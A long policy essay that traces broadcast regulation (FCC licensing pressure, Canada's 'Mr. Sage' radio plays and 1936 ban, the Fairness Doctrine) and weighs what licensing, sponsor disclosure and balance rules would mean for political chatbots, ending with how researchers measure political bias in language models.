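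Roosevelt wanted to use the licensing power against newspapers as well. Only a quarter of them supported him in 1940, and newspapers owned about a third of radio stations. Late that year he pressed the FCC's chairman, James Fly, to hold hearings on whether newspapers should be allowed to own stations. A later chairman recalled that Roosevelt was "constantly putting the blow torch on Larry", as Fly was known. Fly held the hearings in 1941 and never banned newspaper ownership, but he stopped giving newspapers licences for the new FM band. The freeze lasted until his successor ended the inquiry under pressure from Congress. John thinks that historians have been unfair to the FCC of this period, which also wanted listeners to hear a variety of views. But he also says that Roosevelt expected broadcasters to treat him more kindly than newspapers would, because broadcasters were licensed.

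Dean Burch, who chaired the FCC under President Richard Nixon, called this practice "regulation by raised eyebrow". Nixon's aide Charles Colson visited the heads of the three television networks and wrote afterwards that they had been "almost apologetic" and that "ABC will do anything we want". CBS told him that every administration had asked for better coverage and that Nixon's people had been slower than most to complain. According to Samples and Matzko, the networks stayed submissive for about a year, and newspapers took the lead in challenging Nixon. Newspapers did not need a licence, which is plausibly part of the explanation, though they also differ from networks in other ways.

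In 1972 the White House openly offered local stations longer licences that rivals would find harder to challenge, if the stations took responsibility for bias in the network programmes they carried. By then the networks were ready to fight, and the plan failed.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman under President Donald Trump, has made his threats in public. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel joked on ABC about how Trump's supporters were responding to the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said Kimmel's show violated the public interest standard and that the matter could end "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended the show the next day and brought it back after a public outcry. In January 2026 the FCC warned broadcasters that talk shows might not be exempt from the equal opportunities rule, which governs airtime for rival candidates.

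*The Government Shouldn't License Speech* (Jamison, 2026) recounts that Carr that March told stations whose coverage of the war with Iran he considered inaccurate to "correct course before their license renewals come up". By August he was investigating why some local stations had changed networks. When several networks did not air an Oval Office speech live, Trump demanded that they lose their licences, and Carr acknowledged that this could count at renewal.

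These accounts come from people who oppose broadcast licensing, but Carr's threats are not in doubt. Their effect is harder to measure, because ABC also had advertisers and viewers to think about when it suspended Kimmel, and nobody outside a newsroom can count the stories it drops. The FCC did not have to prove anything. Brinkley and Shuler each got a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, but a network that gives in to a threat gets none of these and leaves nothing for a court to review.

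### What is scarce in AI

The case for licensing broadcasters began with interference between their signals. Conversational AI has no equivalent problem, because many companies can run chatbots in the same city without garbling each other's answers. Other things are scarce, however, and each might support a similar argument for licensing.

One scarce resource in AI is computing power, since few companies can afford enough of it to train a leading model. But they buy or rent it on a market, which is how Coase wanted people to get frequencies, and a persuader may not need much. Researchers in the British experiments made a small open-weight model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by scoring its draft replies. A licence for large computing projects would cover the biggest developers but miss many of the people who might use a chatbot to manipulate voters.

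There are also few leading models, because they cost so much to build. This scarcity is more like that of newspapers than of radio, and American law does not treat the expense of printing presses as grounds for licensing newspapers. Still, Johnson's fear of 1926 has some force here. He believed new newspapers could compete with a trust, but very few newcomers can compete with the largest AI companies. If most people got their political information from three or four assistants, the owners could become very powerful, even though the one long trial of covert persuasion found little effect. Competition law could limit each owner's share of the market without anyone having to review what the assistants say.

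Default placement is the closest AI equivalent to a radio frequency. A phone or search engine may come with one assistant preset, and many users will never change it. The company that holds this position keeps its rivals out and gets a ready audience, which campaigns using chatbots have struggled to find. But this scarcity comes from a business decision, and a regulator could require the phone to offer a list of assistants. In 1927, nobody could have given every applicant a clear channel.

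Some reformers look for a justification that does not depend on scarcity. Samples and Matzko describe a University of Chicago committee's proposal to let internet companies keep their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they accept duties taken from broadcasting. An AI company might accept similar duties in return for public computing power or a government contract. The duties would then rest on a bargain instead of the scarcity of frequencies, but officials could still use the threat of ending that bargain to influence the output of the company's models.

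### Open-weight models as an escape route

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, compares open models with pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). During his tenure, the FCC closed a station that was a laptop connected to a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects "pirate AI" if governments license only the largest models, because anyone can download a smaller one and alter it.

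Brinkley's Mexican station is in some ways a closer parallel. He openly moved to a country where the commission had no authority and kept his American audience. A developer abroad can likewise publish a model that Americans download, regardless of US rules. This is easier than what Brinkley did, because he had to build a transmitter and stay on good terms with the Mexican authorities.

Releasing a model's parameters is also much harder to reverse than opening a radio station. XER was a single station in a known place, so an agreement between two governments could help to close it. Once thousands of people have copied a model's parameters, governments cannot recall the copies by treaty. The FCC finds pirate stations by driving around with equipment that traces their signals, but a model running on someone's own computer sends out no such signal.

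Unlike Brinkley's transmitter, however, an open-weight model does not give its user an audience. Anyone in range could find XER by turning the dial, but phone networks, app stores and social media platforms can all block a privately run chatbot. A government could enforce rules through them, such as a ban on chatbots that pose as human campaign volunteers. The ban would have to apply to whoever sends the messages, since the developer may be abroad and may not know how others use its model.

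This limits what licensing developers could achieve against manipulation, but does not make licensing useless. The companies that own the popular assistants run them on their own computers, and a company with millions of paying customers cannot easily move to Mexico to escape regulation.

### Should a public body license AI?

The United States moved close to licensing AI in 2026, without a law like the Radio Act. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About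 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The government built these arrangements for security, and they do not deal with persuasion, but they could still affect it. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model may not want its chatbot to criticise the president. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what officials ask for. Broadcasters in 1930, by contrast, could read the reasons for a decision they disliked and appeal it.

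One argument for a proper licensing body is that it would replace this informal pressure with published rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Such a body could make every large developer run the same tests for manipulation before release, whereas companies now decide for themselves whether to test. It could also require developers to keep records of conversations and let auditors study samples, with safeguards for privacy. The threat of losing a licence might deter a company rich enough to ignore a fine.

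Wheeler agrees with Altman about the agency and the standards but not about the licence. At the FCC he oversaw more than three million licences and came to think they mostly protected the businesses that held them. Broadcasters had persuaded the government to weaken or drop many of their duties to the public but kept their protection from competitors. A licence for large AI models would probably have a similar effect, because the companies already in the lead can best afford the application. That gives them a reason to support licensing, and some of them have proposed it.

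The radio cases also suggest that a licensing body for AI would have to judge, as the Federal Radio Commission did, whether speech serves the public, and would have to do so for far more speech. If it had to decide whether an assistant was fair about immigration or abortion, the party in power would have a strong reason to appoint commissioners who agreed with it. Narrower criteria would help, as would long licences, since frequent renewals gave Roosevelt's officials much of their leverage. But formal limits may not be enough, since Carr could threaten stations with the loss of their licences even though the FCC has never had the power to censor.

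Wheeler would set standards for how AI systems affect people and apply them to everyone. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions although its maker needed no broadcast licence. Persuasion is harder to measure than a stray signal, and a test based only on how far a chatbot moved opinion would penalise good arguments along with bad ones. Rules against specific deceptions, such as inventing a source or pretending to be human, would avoid that problem. The agency would have to prove a breach in court, and a company that lost would pay a penalty and stay in business, as a newspaper does after losing a libel case.

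## Disclosure: naming the sponsor and banning political drama

A duty to name the sponsor of a broadcast applies whatever opinions the broadcast contains, so a government can't easily use it to favour one side.

In the Radio Act of 1927, Congress required any station that received money or anything else of value for a broadcast to announce at the time that it was "paid for or furnished" by that person or company. A similar rule had applied since 1912 to newspapers that used the cheap postal rate, which had to mark paid articles as advertisements. Most radio sponsors were happy to be named, because they were paying for publicity. The rule was weaker against sponsors who wanted to hide, because its wording only required a station to name whoever had paid it, and that could be an agent.

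### Mr. Sage

Canada's October 1935 election showed how little a sponsor's name could reveal. The Conservative prime minister, R. B. Bennett, faced the Liberal leader, William Lyon Mackenzie King, and the Conservatives' advertising agency, J. J. Gibbons, produced a series of radio plays for the campaign. Weir (1965) gives the fullest account in *The Struggle for National Broadcasting in Canada*, and counts six programmes between 7 September and 11 October. The first two aired in Ontario, and Conservatives liked them so much that the other four aired nationally.

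Mr. Sage was a radio character, an elderly Conservative in a small Ontario town who always won political arguments with his neighbours. Neither the newspaper advertisements, which called him "a shrewd observer who sees through the pretences", nor the first programme named a sponsor. The programme came from a studio of the Canadian Radio Broadcasting Commission, which ran the public network and regulated private stations, and many listeners thought the Commission had produced it.

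*Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988) reprints the script. Sage's young friend Bill complains that Bennett has delayed the election. Sage explains that farmers are busy with the harvest, that federal elections must fall on a Monday, and that 7 October is Yom Kippur. Bill concedes, "Oh, Bennett's all right — I just didn't understand." Then Sage's niece Mary telephones. Her husband came back from the war with a bad leg, and King has frightened her by saying that a war between Italy and Ethiopia would draw Canada in.

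Sage tells Bill that King used the same trick in 1930, when "Mr. King's henchmen down there used to call up the farmers" in Quebec and say that their sons would be conscripted if they voted against him. Sage says he knows this because he was staying there with his brother-in-law. He then brings up the Beauharnois affair, in which a power company had given the Liberals about $700,000, and Canada's recovering trade, and predicts that Bennett will win.

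Much of this was ordinary campaign argument, and the Beauharnois money was real. Hector Charlesworth, the Commission's chairman, later called the row "an absurd clamour" over "a piffling affair" and wrote that the remarks about King were no worse than what people said of every party leader on public platforms. But a candidate who told the Quebec story on a platform would have had to explain how he knew it, whereas the programme's eyewitness, Sage's brother-in-law, was invented. In Bill, listeners with doubts about Bennett heard someone like themselves raise those doubts and drop them one by one, and the scriptwriter never gave him a better objection.

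On the morning of the second broadcast, after complaints from the Liberals, Charlesworth telephoned the agency and told it to name the Conservative Party as sponsor and remove the personal attacks. The agency said it could not name the party because the party's committee had not approved the scripts. They agreed that the announcer would name the agency instead, since it was widely known to work for the Conservatives. But the announcer that evening gave only the scriptwriter's name, and the play alluded to the fact that King had not served in the First World War.

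Weir reports that the remaining programmes credited "R. L. Wright and a Group of Conservatives", but Peers (1969), in *The Politics of Canadian Broadcasting*, mentions only Wright. Wright ran the agency's research department, and few listeners can have heard of him. If the announcer gave only his name, the programmes named a sponsor without letting listeners know who was trying to persuade them.

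Charlesworth could have done more. His Commission's 1933 rules prohibited defamatory statements, allowed the Commission to demand any script in advance, and required stations to keep the scripts of paid programmes on file for inspection. He relied instead on a telephone call, perhaps because the government whose party benefited had appointed the Commission.

### The inquiry and the Act of 1936

In his last big speech of the campaign, King promised to stop such broadcasts if he won, and he did win. Weir thinks the plays backfired on the Conservatives. Nobody measured their effect, and a government that had been in office through the worst of the Depression would probably have lost anyway. So Parliament was responding to a deception that had outraged the new prime minister but hadn't been shown to change the election result.

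A parliamentary committee questioned the commissioners and the people who had made the series, and the matter fills 150 pages of its proceedings. The witnesses remembered little, and none could say where the scripts were, despite the rule about keeping them on file. At least one copy ended up in the House of Commons' records. In December, Montagnes (1935), in *Dominion Inquiry Into General Radio Status Is Foreseen*, had repeated a rumour that Mr. Sage was an American actor brought in for the part, but Weir names three men who played him in turn, the first of them on the staff of a Toronto station. Two of the actors told the committee that they had received threats of violence during the series, including a death threat against one of them.

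Earl Lawson, who headed the Conservatives' national committee, took responsibility. He regretted two of the statements but insisted that everything in the broadcasts was true. The committee's report was unanimous, according to Montagnes (1936), in *More Freedom in Sponsored Broadcasts Hoped for in Proposed Canadian Change*. Parliament adopted its proposals on political broadcasting that June in the Canadian Broadcasting Act, which also replaced the Commission with the CBC. Section 22 contained three rules:

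- "Dramatized political broadcasts are prohibited."
- Immediately before and after a political speech, the station had to announce the names of its sponsors and of any political party on whose behalf it was broadcast.
- Nobody could make a political broadcast on the day of a national, provincial or municipal election or on the two days before it.

The second rule went further than the American one, because a station that named only Wright would now have broken the law. The CBC copied all three rules into its regulations, which the Radio Annual (1938) printed for the radio industry. It could have a private station's licence suspended for up to three months for breaking those regulations.

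In the United States, the Republican Party prepared its own political play, *Liberty at the Crossroads*, for the 1936 campaign, but NBC and CBS refused to carry it. These private companies made much the same decision as Canada's Parliament, but they could reverse it without repealing a law.

### From plays to interviews

By the 1940s the CBC was interpreting the drama ban to forbid "any device which could be considered theatrical", such as a programme of questions and answers in the form of dialogue. Parties could broadcast only speeches and announcements. The CBC doesn't explain why it interpreted the ban so broadly, but parties had an obvious reason to try to get around a narrower ban by calling a sketch an interview.

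Whether the drama ban applied had little to do with honesty. A station could have lost its licence for three months if a candidate had answered a reporter's questions in a party broadcast, both under their real names, whereas the ban would not have applied if the candidate had repeated Sage's story about Quebec in a speech. The ban also favoured politicians who could read a speech well over those who were better in conversation.

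Anyone could still put politics into a play if no party was behind it. In 1961 the chairman of the Board of Broadcast Governors, which had taken over regulation from the CBC, told members of Parliament that the restrictions were meant for sponsored party programmes, and that many other programmes involved a political philosophy without being partisan.

Baum (1970), in *Controversial Broadcasting in Canada*, traces how the ban loosened. Parliament kept the ban in a new Act in 1958, but from January 1962 the Board objected only to devices that were "unnecessarily theatrical". The Board also required people in party broadcasts to appear as themselves. In 1968 Parliament left the next regulator to define dramatisation. Baum thought the rules might still stop an actor from reading out a candidate's speech, and that they put candidates who were bad on television at a disadvantage.

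The CBC applied the quiet period before elections more precisely. If a province voted on the 10th of the month and a federal by-election followed on the 15th, the federal candidates could broadcast on the 8th, 9th and 10th, provided they did not discuss provincial matters. But stations could not carry political news items during those three days until the polls closed. The quiet period stopped a party from making a false charge on the radio when its opponents had no time to answer. But if a newspaper printed such a charge, the target could not answer it on the radio.

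### A chatbot called Linda

Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts voters as Linda, a retired teacher from the next town who is worried about school budgets. Linda is a fictional character like Mr. Sage, but voters can talk to her themselves instead of listening to Bill talk to him.

The Canadian sponsor rule would make Linda begin by naming the party she works for. A text conversation has no definite end at which to repeat the name, and a voter may come back two days later, so the notice would have to reappear whenever the conversation resumed. The chatbot should also have to answer truthfully whenever someone asked who was paying for it. The name given would have to be the candidate's or party's, because most voters would learn as little from the name of the firm that supplies the chatbot as they did from Wright's.

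If officials read the drama ban as the CBC did in the 1940s, they would have to prohibit campaign chatbots, because chatbots only answer questions in dialogue. The 1962 requirement that people appear as themselves is much more useful. Under such a rule, a chatbot could explain the candidate's school budget but could not claim to have taught for thirty years. The rule would also have covered the Reddit accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, if a campaign had been running them.

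A chatbot can have a human name without deceiving anyone. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to telephone voters. Ashley told them that it was an AI and spoke in a deliberately robotic voice. Banning false biographies would probably not make chatbots much less persuasive, since chatbots in the British experiments did best by supplying plenty of facts. The ban would still be worthwhile, because a voter who trusts Linda's classroom experience is relying on something that never happened.

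A quiet period would be easy to impose on texts a campaign sends, but would do less good than it did on radio. Opponents usually cannot see what a chatbot told people in private, so more time would not help them answer it. General assistants would need an exemption, because people ask them more questions about elections as polling day approaches, including where and how to vote.

The best argument for a quiet period comes from New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Two days before the vote, a recorded phone call with an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The Canadian ban would have covered that day. But Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, was hiding his identity and probably would not have observed a quiet period.

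### What the law now requires

Since 2019, legislators have revived the naming rule more readily than the other two. But most of the new laws require that people be told a machine is involved, not who is paying for it.

| Law | Applies from | What people must be able to learn | Names the payer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | That an online account is a bot, if its user would otherwise be deceiving people to win a vote or a sale | No |
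| California's law on AI in political advertisements | 1 January 2025 | That AI generated or substantially altered the pictures, sound or video | No, though other state rules do |
| EU regulation on political advertising | 10 October 2025 | That a message is a political advertisement, who sponsors it and which election it concerns | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, chatbots | 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | No |
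| EU AI Act, Article 50, generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | That AI made the content, by means of a mark that software can read | No |

The later date in the last row comes from a May 2026 agreement between the European Parliament and the member states. Within Article 50, the agreement postponed only the requirement to mark content, so the requirement for chatbots to give notice kept its original date.

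In the EU, a campaign using Linda would have to tell voters that she is an AI. It would probably also have to name itself, because the advertising regulation covers messages that a political actor spreads by any means. No court has yet decided whether each reply in a private chat counts as an advertisement.

California's bot law covers bots on public websites and apps, including social networks, but it does not clearly cover ordinary text messages, where campaigns now use chatbots. A prosecutor must also show that the bot's user intended both to mislead people about its identity and to deceive them about the content of its messages. If everything Linda says about school budgets is accurate, the second intent would be very hard to prove.

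By the end of 2025, more than half of American states had laws on deceptive AI images, sound or video in elections. Most require a label, and some ban the material outright close to polling day. The bans are legally weaker. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about candidates, ruling that it violated freedom of speech. These state laws do little about chatbots that only write text.

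### Whether labels weaken the message

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how they respond to it. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the argument, or whether they intended to share it. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more reassuring than a legally required notice would be.

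An earlier trial with real customers found the opposite. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from people or voice chatbots. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, and by less when it did so later. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable.

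The difference is probably that the customers could leave. Gallegos and colleagues paid participants to read one short text, whereas the customers could end the call. A campaign's chatbot is more like the sales call, so a notice in its first message might drive off many of the few voters who now reply. That would also explain why a campaign might prefer to delay the notice, and why Canada's requirement to name the sponsor *before* the speech was sensible. But the effect may be weaker now than in 2019, because customers with more experience of AI minded less, and far more people have such experience today.

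A label can also include more than the word "AI". Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that also described what a chatbot might be used for, and it cut the change in people's views by about half. So if the aim is to make people harder to persuade, the notice should state that the chatbot is being used to win their vote. A party's name might convey that by itself, as it did on Canadian radio, but the name of an unfamiliar committee would not.

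### Making someone answerable

Disclosure can be useful even if it changes no one's mind. When listeners know which party is behind a broadcast, they can hold its candidates responsible, and anyone the broadcast slanders knows whom to sue. The Liberals mainly wanted this accountability in September 1935. A columnist in the Winnipeg Free Press objected as much to the missing label as to the acting when he complained of "unlabelled party propagandists performing as earnest seekers after truth".

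If regulators want disclosure to make someone answerable rather than to weaken the message, the notice can be short and dull, but it has to name someone whom a court or the voters can reach, and somebody has to keep a record of what was said. Canada's 1936 inquiry had Lawson's admission of responsibility but could barely establish what the programmes had contained. The New Hampshire call carried no honest disclosure, but people had recorded it, and investigators traced it through the telephone companies to Kramer. The FCC fined him $6 million, and a company that had transmitted the calls paid $1 million, although a jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges.

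A campaign chatbot holds too many private conversations to publish them all, but its operators write one set of instructions for thousands of voters. A law could require them to file those instructions with the election authority, along with the names of the model and whoever is paying. An official could then see that Linda was instructed to pose as a teacher, without reading what any voter told her. The EU's advertising regulation already requires firms that provide political advertising services to keep records for seven years, though it was not written with chatbot instructions in mind. A dishonest campaign could file one set of instructions and use another, so voters' own saved messages would still matter as evidence.

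Naming people can also endanger them, as the threats against the actors in "Mr. Sage" show. The US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), partly because unpopular speakers may fear retaliation. A government that punishes its critics could use a register of who pays for political messages to find them. Legislators can reduce that danger by requiring disclosure only from candidates, parties and groups that spend more than a set amount, and by leaving out the staff who build the chatbot. Someone who uses an AI model to write a single leaflet would then not have to register.

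## Balance: equal time, fairness and political neutrality

A voter who knows that the Conservatives paid for a broadcast still has not heard what the Liberals would say in reply. Rules on balance try to supply the reply. The words "balance", "fairness" and "neutrality" cover at least four different ideas, and broadcasting authorities have tried all of them:

- Silence: nobody discusses controversial subjects on the air.
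- Equal opportunities: a station that lets one candidate speak must offer rivals the same.
- Contrasting views: a station must cover public issues and air more than one side of them.
- Balance across outlets: each broadcaster can be as one-sided as it likes, because others with different outlooks also get airtime.

### How each idea worked

In January 1927 the Postmaster General forbade the BBC to broadcast on matters of political, industrial or religious controversy, or to give its own opinion on public policy. This was easy to enforce because Britain had only one broadcaster and it depended on his licence. The BBC could report a government decision as news, but a talk attacking the decision would have counted as controversy, so the rule favoured whoever was in office. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots likewise help the stronger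 side when they take no position.

In March 1928 the government lifted its ban on controversial broadcasts as an experiment, but still barred the BBC from broadcasting its own opinions. The BBC now had to find speakers for each side, and on party politics it mostly let the party leaders choose them. This kept out people who disagreed with their own leaders, such as Winston Churchill, who spent years trying to get on the air to oppose Conservative policy on India.

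Congress enacted the American equal opportunities rule in the Radio Act of 1927 and repeated it in 1934. If a station sold an hour to one candidate, it had to sell an hour to the others on the same terms, and it could not censor what they said. The rule gave no airtime to candidates who could not afford it. It also did not cover a candidate's supporters, and a station could avoid it by refusing all candidates. A candidate who was turned away could complain to the commission, which only had to compare minutes and prices.

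Minor candidates made the equal-time rule awkward to apply. In 1959 the FCC decided that Lar Daly, a fringe rival of Chicago's mayor, Richard J. Daley, was entitled to equal time because of news film showing the mayor. Congress exempted news programmes within months. The rule still covered debates, so a network that invited the two main presidential candidates would have owed time to dozens of others. According to *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett, 2018), Congress suspended the rule for the Kennedy–Nixon debates of 1960, and there were no more presidential debates until the government relaxed it in 1976.

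In the Netherlands, Catholics, Protestants and socialists already had their own schools and unions, and party-linked newspapers were common, as *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* (2020) notes. Broadcasting followed the same pattern. A 1930 decree gave equal shares of airtime to the Catholic KRO, the Protestant NCRV, the socialist VARA and the AVRO, which called itself neutral and appealed mainly to liberals. Smaller groups got much less. No association had to air anyone else's views, but officials still checked programmes for threats to morals and public order, which caused the socialists particular trouble. The system gave each large community a voice, but a Catholic family that listened only to KRO might never hear socialist views.

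### From Mayflower to repeal

The American duty to air contrasting views grew out of a case about a station owner's opinions. WAAB in Massachusetts belonged to the Yankee Network, which often criticised Roosevelt. When WAAB's licence came up for renewal in 1939, Mayflower, a company owned by a disgruntled former Yankee employee, applied for the frequency. The FCC let WAAB keep it, but only after Yankee promised to stop broadcasting editorials. The FCC wrote in 1941 that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate", and Samples and Matzko point out that this suited Roosevelt well.

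By the end of the 1940s the FCC could see that station owners were avoiding opinion altogether. In a 1949 report it allowed them to editorialise again and set out what became the Fairness Doctrine. A station had to give a reasonable amount of time to controversial public issues and let listeners hear contrasting views on them. It could choose the speakers and the format, and it did not have to balance each programme as long as its coverage of an issue was fair overall.

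The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring stations itself. It asked the station to respond, and could count a breach against it when its licence came up for renewal. According to Samples and Matzko, the FCC did not try to enforce the fairness doctrine until 1963, when conservative broadcasters were attacking President John F. Kennedy's nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy told his new FCC chairman that it was "important that stations be kept fair", and the White House secretly organised a citizens' committee to demand time for replies. That autumn the FCC ruled that a station had to provide this time free if the other side could not pay. In the last weeks of the 1964 campaign, the Democrats used the doctrine to get some 1,700 free broadcasts.

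One dispute from that campaign reached the Supreme Court. In November 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried a talk in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a book against the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to answer, and the station refused. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969) the court unanimously sided with Cook. Justice Byron White argued that because spectrum was scarce, the government could require the few licence holders to share their frequencies, and that the listeners' right to hear took priority over the broadcaster's freedom to decide what to air. The industry warned that stations would respond by dropping controversial subjects. White thought this speculative, and said the court could reconsider if it happened.

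A case from Jackson, Mississippi, shows the fairness doctrine at its best. The television station WLBT supported segregation and kept the civil rights movement largely off the air. Black residents and a national church challenged its licence. The FCC renewed it anyway, but a federal appeals court overturned the renewal in 1969.

In 1985, under President Ronald Reagan, the FCC concluded that its fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. It also concluded that scarcity no longer justified the doctrine, since the country had about 10,000 radio stations and fewer than 1,700 daily newspapers. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but Reagan vetoed it, and that August the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine. The equal opportunities rule survived because it is a statute, so the FCC could invoke it against talk shows in 2026.

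### The argument for requiring balance

Supporters of the Fairness Doctrine reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People who hear only one side of an issue can't tell what the speaker has left out.
2. Many of them will not go looking for the other side.
3. A small number of station owners decide what most people hear.
4. Officials can judge whether a station has left out an important view without favouring their own.
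5. Stations that must air both sides will go on covering controversial subjects.
6. The government should therefore require stations to air contrasting views.

The evidence supports the first two premises well. Father Coughlin seems to have turned many of his listeners against Roosevelt, although they could have heard his rivals by turning the dial. Cigarette advertising provides evidence that hearing the other side matters. In 1967 the FCC ruled that cigarette advertisements raised a controversial issue, and stations began to carry roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three advertisements. Consumption per adult fell in each of the next three years. In 1971 a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect, which also ended the stations' duty to air the replies. Consumption then rose slightly. Other things affected smoking in those years, but this is the pattern we would expect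 if the replies had been reducing it.

The premise about station owners was much stronger in 1949 than in 1987, though the number of stations is weak evidence of how many people listened to each.

**Who decides what counts as a side?** In the cigarette ruling, the FCC accepted that an advertisement could be one side of a controversy. Environmentalists then asked for time to answer advertisements for cars and petrol. In 1974 the FCC stopped applying the doctrine to ordinary product advertising. It had also told stations that they need not give time to Communists. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but they were not neutral, because officials had to decide which disagreements were respectable enough to need two sides. Samples and Matzko found that in the 1960s the FCC enforced its stricter rules only against stations that aired conservative programmes.

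Many stations avoided controversy. Giving away airtime for replies cost money, which a small station could save by dropping the programme that drew complaints. Samples and Matzko count hundreds of stations that dropped conservative programmes under pressure in the 1960s, though the fairness doctrine was not the only cause, since the government also used tax audits against the broadcasters. Stations also had a duty to cover public issues, which in theory should have stopped them from avoiding controversy, but the FCC almost never enforced it. In a rare exception in 1976, the FCC found that a West Virginia station had neglected strip mining, a major local issue.

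In 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in newspapers, partly because editors might avoid controversy so that they wouldn't have to print replies. Five years earlier, the same court had called this danger speculative for radio.

After the doctrine was repealed, stations broadcast much more political talk. Hazlett and another economist, David Sosa, found in a 1997 study that the share of AM stations with a news or talk format rose from about 7% in 1987 to more than a quarter in 1995. This supports the view that the doctrine had discouraged discussion, but less strongly than it seems to, because music was moving to FM at the same time, which left AM stations short of programmes, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute.

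The new programmes were seldom balanced. In 2007 the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, classed 91% of the weekday talk on 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners as conservative. So repeal probably increased the amount of political argument on radio and reduced the chance of hearing both sides on one station. Neither study measured whether listeners became easier to manipulate.

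### A request for the best case for a tax cut

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best case for cutting income tax.

| Idea | What the answer would have to do |
|---|---|
| Silence | Decline, or give only facts such as the current rates |
| Equal opportunities | Argue for the cut, as well as the chatbot would argue against it for another user |
| Contrasting views | Argue for the cut and include the main objections, such as lost revenue and who gains most |
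| Balance across outlets | Follow the known outlook of that chatbot, while other chatbots argue the other way |

Silence is the least useful response, since the user wanted an argument and could find one in any newspaper. Even bare facts may not be neutral. Fisher and colleagues observe that if a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies with the current share, the user may take this as approval of that share.

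Under an equal opportunities rule, a chatbot would have to answer a request for the case against a tax cut as well as it answers a request for the case in favor. It would not have to volunteer the other side, so a user who never asks for it might never see it.

The contrasting views rule works differently for chatbots than for radio. A radio station could air the case for a tax cut on Monday and the case against it on Thursday, and many of the same people would hear both. Chatbot users have separate conversations, so if a company has to balance only its total output, it can comply even when every user hears only one side.

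Suppose 900 users ask a chatbot for the case for a tax cut and 100 ask for the case against, and it answers them all equally well, giving each only the side requested. It has treated the users the same, but nine tenths of its output favours the cut. The company could even out the total only by giving the 900 something other than what they requested. Requiring both sides in every reply would correct the imbalance, but it would mean longer answers and lecturing people who already know the objections, such as a student preparing for a debate.

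A balanced total can also hide manipulation if a company sends arguments for the tax cut to undecided voters and an equal number against it to people who have already decided.

Under the Dutch idea, a party, church or union could run its own chatbot, and users would choose one knowing its outlook. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity". No official would have to judge the chatbots' answers. The approach requires real competition, so *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* suggests using competition law to increase the number of internet platforms. The Dutch broadcasting associations had guaranteed airtime, but a small party's chatbot would have to compete with the assistant that comes with the phone.

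The best rule probably depends on what the user asks. A chatbot asked for one side can give it, say that it is one side and offer the other, but the same answer would be card stacking if the user had asked whether taxes *should* come down. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate standard of neutrality for each type of question, including requests to argue a position. It also warns against presenting strong and weak evidence as equals. A reply about tax should not give the claim that income tax cuts usually pay for themselves as much weight as the evidence against it, although some politicians would call this unequal treatment bias.

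### How researchers measure even-handedness

The method in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
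- covering one side when the user has not asked for that
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI's newest models at the time, two versions of GPT-5, scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier ones. All the models showed more bias on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 responses were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 2% of those. The grader was also GPT-5, so it might miss biases it shares with the models it graded.

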